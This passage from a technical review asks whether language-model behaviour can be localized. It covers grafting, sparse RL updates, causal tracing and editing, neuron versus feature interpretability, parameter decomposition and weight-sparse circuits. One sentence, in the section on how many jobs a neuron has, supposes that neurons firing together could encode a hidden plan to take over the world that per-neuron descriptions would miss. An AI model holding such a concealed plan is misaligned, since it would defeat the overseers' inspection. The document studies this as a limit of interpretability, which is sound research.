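Here θ is the list of all the weights, and the mask m is 1 for the weights that take their trained value and 0 for the rest. This is called grafting. A mask covering about 0.01 percent of the weights recovered more than 95 percent of the trained model's performance. In a model trained on several tasks, the masks for different tasks had almost no weights in common, though the masks for similar tasks overlapped more.

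This directly supports the third premise, but it concerns only the change to the model, not the whole skill. A model that can already interpret film reviews may need only a small adjustment to label them as positive or negative. The graft contains only that adjustment, and the ability to interpret reviews remains in the 99.99 percent of weights outside the mask.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found what looked like sparse changes without any mask. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers written by someone else. Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models before and after each kind of training and measured the share of weights that stayed the same:

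update sparsity = 1 − ‖θ_after − θ_before‖₀ / n

where n is the number of weights. Reinforcement learning had left 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning only 6 to 15 percent. They then repeated two training runs with updates allowed only for the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were nearly identical to the originals and did slightly better on average.

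However, the changed weights were spread throughout the model. Nearly every matrix in every layer had about the same share of them, so they weren't concentrated in heads, feedforward layers or a range of layers. Which weights changed also depended only partly on what the model was learning. In one comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same model on two quite different datasets. Of the weights that changed in the run with fewer changes, 67 percent also changed in the other, compared with the 37 percent expected by chance. If each skill had its own weights, we would expect little overlap between unrelated datasets.

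### Changes too small to see

Later work showed that much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Most models store their weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has only two to three significant decimal digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain that a change to a weight w disappears in this format if it is smaller than roughly |w|/256. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. A typical step of reinforcement learning changes a weight by only about 0.000003. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small changes add up, so the stored value moves after about 26 steps in the same direction. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of the stored values stayed the same at each step, even though about 99 percent of the weights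 had nonzero gradients.

*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same pattern in a 30-billion-parameter model. The updates were hardly sparse at 32 bits and became sparser with each lower-precision format.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that Mukherjee and colleagues' test for unchanged weights is unreliable. It counts two weights as equal when they differ by less than 0.00001, but the spacing of bfloat16 numbers depends on their size. Mukherjee and colleagues' own appendix supports this criticism, since a stricter tolerance lowers the share of unchanged weights in one model from 96 to 72 percent. Using a test that adapts to the spacing, Zhu and colleagues still found that reinforcement learning left far more weights unchanged (36 to 92 percent) than supervised fine-tuning did (0.6 to 19 percent). But most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning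 rate, which made more of the small changes large enough to register.

Zhu and colleagues don't think rounding is the full explanation. Different teams had trained five models from the same starting weights on maths, code or a mixture, and the models had changed in similar places. The overlap between two runs, measured as the number of weights changed in both divided by the number changed in either, was 0.55 to 0.60 in the layer they examined, against 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. The changed weights formed stripes along the rows or columns of the matrices. When they rotated parts of the original model in a way that left its behaviour the same, the overlap went away. So the location of the changes seems to depend mainly on how the original model's weights happen to be arranged, and very little on what the model is learning.

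This weakens the case for using such changes to localize a skill. It also makes the result of the retraining experiment less surprising, since freezing weights that would hardly have moved should make little difference.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that sparse updates might explain why models forget less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. This would make sense if old skills resided in the weights that training left unchanged. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) confirmed the difference in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on maths, science questions and tool use, but the sparsity of the update didn't consistently predict forgetting. A better predictor was how far training had shifted the probabilities of the model's answers on the new task. In a small image model, this shift accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, and supervised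 fine-tuning on labels chosen to keep the shift small caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Small changes in behaviour, rather than sparse updates, therefore seem to protect old skills.

### Reading, intervening and editing

Some of the disagreement about localization comes from different meanings of "where". It can mean where a simple classifier can recover information from the model's activations, where an intervention such as ablation or patching changes the behaviour, or where changing the weights works best.

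The layers where a fact can be read, the layers the answer depends on, and the layers where the fact can be edited may differ even in a simple case. Suppose that layer 5 writes "Italy" into the residual stream at the token "Rome", and a head in layer 20 copies it to the last token, where the model predicts the answer. A classifier could read "Italy" from the stream anywhere between these layers, because nothing erases it. Removing layer 5 or the head in layer 20 would change the answer, but removing layer 12 would not. Someone could still change the answer by editing layer 12 to add "France" strongly enough to outweigh "Italy", even though layer 12 played no part in the original answer.

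Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this happens in practice. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of denoising:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save the feedforward layers' outputs.
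2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 92 percent to 0.1 percent.
3. Restore the saved outputs at one token, for a few neighbouring layers, and see how much of the lost probability returns.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that restoration recovers. If restoring the layers around layer 6 raised the probability of "Seattle" from 0.1 to 46 percent, the effect there would be about 0.5.

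They then edited each fact with ROME, a method that changes the second matrix of one feedforward layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. Its inventors had used average tracing effects to choose which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues measured success as

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer, so a score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it. They repeated the edits at nine different layers.

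The size of the tracing effect at a layer barely helped predict whether an edit there would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent. ROME could also edit facts in the early layers when tracing had located them in layers 16 to 20.

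One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so tracing had very little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results in harder conditions, using three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite the noise, which is nearly the same task as tracing itself. The result also held for paraphrased prompts, for another dataset, for GPT-2 XL, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero.

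Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model, which is a different question from where best to intervene. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They tested only short factual statements in English and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Later studies have mostly supported the distinction. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found that well-optimized changes to randomly chosen attention heads worked about as well as changes to heads selected by a localization method. A successful edit therefore can't confirm that the behaviour was located in the edited heads. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee et al., 2025) used models set up so that the weights holding certain information were known. Restricting the removal to those weights didn't reliably improve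 the balance between forgetting that information and keeping the rest.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found more support for localization in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They trained only the components that look up a fact, rather than those selected by tracing effects on the output. Facts removed this way were harder to recover by rephrasing the question or retraining the model. Hase and colleagues didn't test whether an edited model could relearn the old answer. Editing almost any layer may be enough to make a model give a new answer, but permanently removing the old one may require finding the components that supply it.

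## Whether heads and neurons are the right units

Removing attention heads one at a time can only localize a behaviour to whole heads. If a behaviour depends on a small part of each of twenty heads, it will look spread out, and removing those heads will also damage whatever else they do. Under the fourth premise, the parts that matter coincide with units such as heads and neurons, so this should be rare. Much of the field gave up on neurons around 2023, but in 2026 several groups argued that this had been premature.

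### What the nonlinear function singles out

The case for neurons rests on the nonlinear function. Suppose a feedforward layer uses ReLU and has two neurons, whose weighted sums are 2 and −2. ReLU keeps the 2 and replaces the −2 with 0. If we instead treat the two sums as a point on a plane and turn the axes by 45 degrees, the coordinates become 0 and −2.8. ReLU makes these 0 and 0, and they are still 0 and 0 when we turn the axes back. The layer would compute something different along the new axes, so the neurons aren't an arbitrary choice.

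A basis is a choice of axes, and researchers call it privileged when the architecture singles it out. The neurons form a privileged basis because the layer can only switch off activity along their axes. This makes training somewhat more likely to align useful distinctions with individual neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that any given neuron represents something.

Attention heads have a weaker claim. Each head has its own softmax and therefore its own pattern of attention, but what the heads copy simply adds up. If two heads put the same weights aᵢⱼ on the same tokens, their joint output is

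Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ (W_V¹W_O¹ + W_V²W_O²)

and only the sum in brackets affects the model. Training could put a computation entirely in one of the heads or split it between them in countless ways, within the limits of the heads' sizes, and the model would behave identically. Nothing in the architecture favours the tidy arrangement.

### Three concepts in two neurons

The best-known evidence against treating neurons as the right units came from InceptionV1, an image model in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it seems to have several unrelated functions. The leading explanation was superposition, in which concepts share neurons because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

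Two neurons are enough to show how this works. The table gives their values for three concepts. (Neurons in the gated feedforward layers of current models can be negative as well as positive.)

| Subject of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Tax | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Chess | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can check for a concept by taking the dot product of the two values with that concept's row. For a text about tax, the result is 1 for tax and −0.5 for the other two concepts, and ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0. The layer can therefore read all three concepts, even though neuron 1 is active for each.

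Superposition fails when concepts occur together. A text about both dogs and tax gives (0.5, 0.87), which reads as half dogs and half tax. A text about all three subjects gives (0, 0), from which none of them can be read. Other arrangements can produce false readings, as in the five-concept version in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, where "dog" and "heart" together can look like "apple". Superposition is therefore only worthwhile if most concepts are absent most of the time.

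Ablation gives a misleading picture of such a model. Setting neuron 1 to zero makes dogs unreadable and also lowers the readings for tax and chess from 1 to about 0.75, so the neuron seems to have a part in everything and tax seems to depend on both neurons. But a text about tax involves only one concept, so the same computation is as sparse as possible when described in concepts, even though it is spread over every unit when described in neurons.

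This kind of overlap is hard to avoid in the residual stream. OPT-66B, for example, has 256 neurons for every dimension of the stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the neurons need compression much less than the residual stream does, and that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also argues that the burden of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefit.

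### Learning a new set of units

In 2023, the common view was that neurons were in superposition too. Anthropic (2023) studied a small one-layer model and concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron scored 0 on the study's interpretability scale, which ran from 0 to 14.

The alternative was to learn the units with a sparse autoencoder, like those that Borobia and colleagues trained on pruned models. From a vector x, it computes one activation per feature:

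f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Here g is a nonlinear function, and training sets the matrix W_enc and the two constant vectors b_pre and b_enc. The autoencoder then reconstructs x by adding up the features' directions, each weighted by its entry in f. In the classic version, training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations.

In the toy example, the penalty leads the autoencoder to learn features that match concepts rather than neurons. The autoencoder could rebuild the vector for tax, (−0.5, 0.87), from directions that match the two neurons, but the activations would have a total size of 1.37. With a single feature pointing towards tax, the total is 1. If the autoencoder has room for three features and is trained on enough texts that are each about one subject, it should learn one feature for each of the three concepts.

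In real models, the rebuilt vector is only an approximation, and nobody knows what the error contains. One concept may split into several features when the dictionary gets larger. Borobia and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting values may share very few features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes widespread disappointment by 2024 and 2025. Features that had looked clear turned out to be vague, and attempts to use them for tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

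Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing models fully into interpretable components. In an *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team reported that over the past year it had shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

### A grammar circuit made of neurons

Because learned features have these problems, it matters whether neurons are as bad as people thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-8B on the simple task of choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject. For example, "The parents" needs "are" rather than "is". Some sentences put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

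They traced each circuit in four steps:

1. Run the model on a sentence and on a counterpart in which the subject's number is different, and record how much each neuron's value changes.
2. Multiply that change by the gradient of the measured behaviour, which is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one.
3. Average the scores over 300 pairs of sentences and keep the neurons with the highest scores.
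4. On 40 new pairs, set all the other neurons to their average values and see how much of the logit difference remains.

This resembles attribution patching, which can be very inaccurate because the network is so nonlinear. Arora and colleagues therefore used a method called RelP, which takes the gradient from a linearized version of the model. For each sentence, RelP treats some of the quantities in each nonlinear step as constants, including the attention weights and the size by which the model divides the residual stream. SiLU(z) is z multiplied by a factor that depends on z, and RelP holds that factor fixed.

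Products need one more correction. Suppose a gated neuron multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6. The gradient with respect to the 2 is 3, and the gradient with respect to the 3 is 2, so multiplying each value by its gradient gives each factor a credit of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradients, which brings the total back to 6. With these rules, the credit in each layer adds up to the same amount. The linearization is used only to choose the neurons, and the final test runs on the original model.

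That test gives two scores. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that the circuit preserves:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_intact − m_none)

Here m_circuit is the logit difference with only the circuit's neurons intact, m_none is the difference with every neuron set to its average, and m_intact is the difference in the full model. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's neurons set to their averages and the others intact. An ideal circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so it is both sufficient and necessary.

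About a hundred neurons were enough to control the choice of verb form, and with about 200 both scores were nearly perfect. Arora and colleagues counted a neuron separately at each token, and even so these are a tiny share of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons. The neuron circuits were about as sparse as circuits made from autoencoder features. Neurons had done somewhat worse than features with an older attribution method, which averages the gradient over ten points between the two sentences' values.

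The most informative comparison, made without an autoencoder, is between neurons and the entries of the feedforward layers' outputs, which many earlier studies had used in place of neurons. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from these entries had to be about a hundred times larger than circuits built from neurons. A layer's output is its neurons' values multiplied by a matrix, so the computation is the same, but the matrix mixes the neurons together. Some of the evidence that neurons aren't sparse therefore came from measuring the layers' outputs instead of the neurons.

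The circuit does less than the phrase "subject-verb agreement" implies. The test disables only neurons, so every attention head keeps working, including whichever heads carry the subject's number to the verb. Averaging also preserves anything the sentences all share, such as the information that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons account for the difference between singular and plural in four fixed sentence patterns, and much of the model's grammatical ability lies outside the circuit.

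Arora and colleagues got similar results when they scored neurons without matched pairs of sentences, and when they tested two Gemma 2 models. They also traced how a model answers questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons corresponded to single steps, such as finding the state, and changing their values changed the answer. Other researchers had already traced this task with learned features and found much the same thing.

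### How many jobs a neuron has

A neuron in the grammar circuit might still do something unrelated on other text. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons don't. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the cat-and-car neuron and propose superposition as the explanation.

The essay's main estimate comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with small related ones, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

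Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On this account, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car both have.

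Under superposition, a model that is short of neurons should represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons, whereas under recursive generalization its neurons should cover broader categories. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and found broader categories in the smaller models, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger model had several. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were interpretable, but 99 to 100 percent were in the improved version, with the same model size and training data. He attributes the change to architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. These are image models, and the evidence on language models is less controlled.

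Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He objects, among other things, that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

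One neuron responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself". The two have a common history in the neuron's training, but no property of the text unites them. Whether responding to both counts as one job depends on whether the standard is how the neuron came to respond to them or what they have in common. For localization, the practical question is what else breaks when someone removes the neuron. Deleting it to change how a model handles the letters "iy" could also affect how the model handles a phrase about home repairs, whatever the reason the neuron responds to both.

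Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately also makes the standard easier to meet. A neuron that activated positively on dogs and negatively on tax would count as two clean poles, but ablating it would damage the model's performance on both subjects.

Cammarata acknowledges much of this. He writes that the percentage depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how many of the weaker activations are included, since these tend to bring in more loosely related subjects. One neuron, for example, activates strongly on Donald Trump and weakly on things such as red campaign hats and people connected with him. Cammarata included the percentage mainly because early readers felt lost without one. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, about 97 percent of poles were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. This is a weaker claim than saying that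 these poles have one job each, because a pole with two related jobs would also qualify.

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of GPT-2 XL's neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata, working with current AI tools, now says about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. GPT-2 XL hasn't changed since 2023, so the whole increase must come from better tools, a different standard or both. The two figures alone can't show how much each contributed, but Nanda's objection is a reason to suspect that the standard accounts for part of the increase.

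Nanda's other objection would hold even if every neuron had one clear function. As the Hindustan Times describes it, neurons act in combination, so understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In a whimsical example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rule out a behaviour. A hundred thousand neurons form about five billion pairs, and a list of what each neuron means doesn't show which pairs have a special effect.

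### Predicting what a neuron will do

One way around the dispute about "one job" is to test whether a description of a neuron predicts anything. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper also co-written by Cammarata. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the cases into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For instance, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

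AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and a separate model, given only that description, predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The test was easier than that figure suggests, because the alternatives were random passages. The one-word description "Colorado" would do well on such a test, since random text rarely mentions the state.

In a harder test, the model had to simulate a neuron's value token by token where its activation was high. Substituting the simulated values for an ablated neuron reversed 73 percent of the reversible damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens. These results are hard to explain if the descriptions fit only the top few examples.

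The descriptions of neurons mostly concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that this omits little, since zeroing the weakest 92 percent of activations in the model's experts raised its loss by only 2.9 percent. However, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that larger models need more neurons per token, even as the share they need falls. Tigges and colleagues also state that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They claim that a neuron has a few roles that someone can describe, which is more modest than the claim in the title of Cammarata's essay and probably closer to the truth.

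### What a neuron adds

Most judgments about polysemantic neurons are based on the texts that make them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead judged neurons by the vectors they add to the residual stream. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

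One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture, and an existing automated description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron could pass this test even if its vector helps with one concept on some texts and an unrelated one on others. Removing that neuron would affect both concepts. The result is therefore better evidence that one can read what a neuron is doing in a given case than that it always does the same thing.

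They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that facts are distributed, so making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent related concepts. The units can therefore be readable even when the behaviour is not confined to a few of them. The fourth premise would then be true for facts, but someone looking for a single neuron that stores a fact would still fail.

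In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to steer a model's behaviour and to detect harmful text. Steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Detection with neurons worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are useful for these tasks partly because they need no further training.

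### Taking the weights apart

Neurons and autoencoder features are both units of activation, so neither directly shows which weights carry out a computation. A circuit of neurons also leaves out the attention layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) instead divides the weights into pieces that need not follow the boundaries of heads or neurons, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition.

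The pieces are rank-one matrices. Such a matrix measures its input along one direction and writes the result along another. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two of them:

| Piece | Rows | Output for input (1, 1) | Output for input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece 1 | (2, 2) and (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Piece 2 | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |
| Whole matrix | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | (4, 4) | (2, −2) |

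For each of these inputs, only one piece affects the output, so the other can be removed without changing it. But removing any one of the four weights changes the output for both inputs. For example, deleting the 1 in the top row would change the output for (1, 1) from (4, 4) to (3, 4). Pruning individual weights would therefore find no sparsity in this matrix, even though it divides into two parts with separate functions.

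The same matrix has many other decompositions. If the inputs were always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the natural pieces would be its two columns. The method therefore has to find pieces that suit the inputs the model actually receives. It works as follows:

1. Write every weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, plus a small remainder that makes the total exactly equal to the original weights. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for computations on concepts in superposition.
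2. Train a second network to estimate each piece's importance g for each token, from 0 if the piece is removable to 1 if it is necessary.
3. Multiply each piece by a mask m that can take any value between g and 1. A necessary piece stays whole, and an unimportant one can be wholly or partly removed.
4. Run the model with the masked pieces and compare its output probabilities with the intact model's.
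5. Adjust the pieces and the importance estimates so that the outputs stay close while the importance values are as low as possible. A further penalty discourages pieces that are important on many different inputs.

"Adversarial" refers to how masks are chosen in step 3. If the test only removed all the unimportant pieces together, a decomposition could pass by accident. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both look unimportant, but removing only one changes it by 5. Braun and colleagues want a model that still works with any combination of unimportant pieces removed. They can't test every combination, so besides drawing masks at random, they adjust some by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible, then train the decomposition to withstand them.

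This is a much stricter standard than a circuit usually has to meet. Chen, Jin and colleagues found a second subnetwork for the Mary and John task that worked in isolation but couldn't stand in for the first within the full model. It would probably fail this test if an adversary could choose which of the other parts to remove. The method is also less likely to miss redundant parts. It compares probabilities rather than top answers, so it should count both heads in the earlier two-head example as important.

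Braun and colleagues applied the decomposition method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found that most pieces were interpretable, both in the texts where they mattered and in how they interacted. For a given number of active pieces, the decomposition reproduced the model's output better than transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a feedforward layer with sparse features. It was also less likely to split one function into several.

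The attention layers provide the clearest evidence against treating heads as units. Braun and colleagues found pieces with specialized functions that extended over several heads and worked together on recognizable computations. Ablating that model's heads one by one would have shown a little of each computation in each head. The addition formula for heads allows this, and there is now an example in a trained language model. This doesn't refute the studies in which one or two heads mattered enormously for maths, because a computation that is split across several heads in one model can be concentrated in a single head in another.

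The results for feedforward layers were more favourable to the existing units, neurons. Linsefors points out that the decomposition found fewer pieces in use in these layers than there are neurons, even though the method allows more. If the neurons held many extra computations in superposition, one would expect more pieces than neurons. But the count would also be low if the method had missed rare computations, and Linsefors's argument only concerns models that use nearly all of their capacity.

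Braun and colleagues also used their pieces to edit by hand the part of the model that predicts emoticons, and the edit had the effect they intended. They present this as a proof of concept. The edit's success is weaker evidence of where the behaviour is located than it might appear, because edits have often worked in places that localization methods did not select.

The method has so far been shown to work only at a small scale. Llama-3.1-8B has about 120 times as many parameters as the model tested, and training requires running the model repeatedly, searching for damaging masks and using a second network to estimate importance. Gradient ascent may also miss the most damaging combination, so a decomposition that passes could still fail under some removals. Braun and colleagues aren't sure they chose the best measure of simplicity, and a different one could lead to a different division of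 the same weights.

Decomposition methods also assume that a network doesn't use all of its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise there would be no separable parts to find. Their training rewards decompositions in which few pieces matter, so finding some sparsity is unsurprising. The evidence is in how few pieces are enough to keep the output accurate under adversarial ablation. It would also help to run the same method on a network with random weights, a control that mask searches need too.

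## Models trained to be sparse

Pruning studies measure how much of an ordinary model one can remove. Another way to test the argument is to train a model to be sparse. If sparsity makes behaviour localizable, such a model should use a smaller part of itself for each task than an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran this experiment with the weight-sparse transformers mentioned earlier.

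### Keeping only the largest weights

The researchers' models resemble GPT-2, and most have eight layers and were trained only on Python code. After every training step, the researchers kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100 percent and fell steadily over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models.

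Enforcing sparsity during training lets the model adapt to the constraint, unlike pruning a finished model. A weight set to zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if it grows large enough to displace another. With a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, keeping one weight in a hundred leaves the average neuron with about 20 inputs instead of 2,048. Spreading a concept over many neurons would use up scarce connections, so training favours keeping it in a few neurons.

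To test whether this worked, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a Python snippet. One task is to close a string with the right quotation mark, and another is to recognize whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right continuation.

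The nodes of these circuits are much smaller than heads. They are single neurons, single channels of attention heads, and single entries of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. The search has four steps:

1. Give every node a trainable number. Nodes with a positive number stay active, and the others are frozen at their average activation over the training text.
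2. Run the model on the task, and add to its loss a penalty for every active node.
3. Adjust the numbers to lower this total, using the slope of a smooth curve in place of the abrupt switch between on and off.
4. After many rounds, choose the cutoff at which the circuit just reaches the target loss.

The circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. They were sufficient for the task, because the model could still do it with everything else frozen. They were also necessary, because freezing only a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance.

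Some of the sixteenfold gap may come from how circuit size is measured. Gao and colleagues mainly count edges, but their search removes nodes. If ten neurons read from the same ten channels, a dense model's circuit has 100 edges between them, even if most of those weights are negligible, while a sparse model's might have 15. The difference in the number of nodes could therefore be much smaller than sixteenfold.

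Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on two-layer models trained on simple stories, counting nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks that involve choosing the right pronoun. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The main result therefore mostly holds when nodes are counted, but it varies with the task.

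### A circuit for closing strings

Gao and colleagues worked out by hand what the nodes do in three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Each took about a day. The simplest closes strings, so that a string opened with a double quote also ends with one. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. In the first feedforward layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron registers which kind it is, with a positive value for a double quote and a negative value for a single one.
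2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. The last token therefore attends to the opening quotation mark and ignores the text in between.
3. The head copies the value to the last token. A positive value raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

The head's query hardly depends on the text. Holding the query constant raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero.

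This is about as localized as a behaviour can be, and the parts match nameable units. But they aren't used only for closing strings. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. The third premise also requires that other abilities survive the removal, which the test of necessity doesn't show.

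### A circuit that predicts its own failures

A second circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. Each opening bracket produces a signal, and an attention head averages that signal over all the tokens so far. This average indicates how deeply the list is nested. If it exceeds a threshold, a later head raises the score of a double bracket.

Averaging is a poor way to count, because the result also depends on the length of the text. The table shows this with invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

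| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Predicted ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | one bracket |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | two brackets |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | one bracket (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | two brackets (wrong) |

Both mistakes occurred in the unpruned model. As nested lists got longer, the model's errors closely followed the fall in the averaged signal. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

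This is stronger evidence than a low loss on the original task, because predictions based on the circuit held for the whole model on inputs not used to find it. The dense models' failure suggests that they average too, though other mechanisms could also get worse with length. It doesn't show that they do so with an equally compact mechanism.

Parts of a model can duplicate each other even when it has very few nonzero weights. The circuit as drawn, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, leaves out one such duplicate. Another attention layer writes nearly the same nesting signal to the same place in the residual stream. Gao and colleagues removed this duplicate and scaled up the original to compensate. To check that it was a duplicate, they replaced it in the full model with a multiple of the original signal. This raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they zeroed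 the duplicate.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token that gives its type. When the name appears again, a second head uses the name to find that token and copies the type from it. Gao and colleagues could only partly explain this circuit.

These examples aren't typical of the models as a whole. Leo Gao, the study's first author, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that randomly selected neurons and connections are generally much less interpretable than those in the circuits.

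### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A search over masks can assemble a network that does a task in a way the intact model doesn't. Drori found that this also happens in weight-sparse models.

In one test, Drori replaced a sensible task with a nonsensical one. The sensible task was to follow a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods" with "she" or "he". In the nonsensical version, the right answer was "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95 percent of these right. The sensible task needed only about 10 nodes, but 30 is still very few for a task the model never learned.

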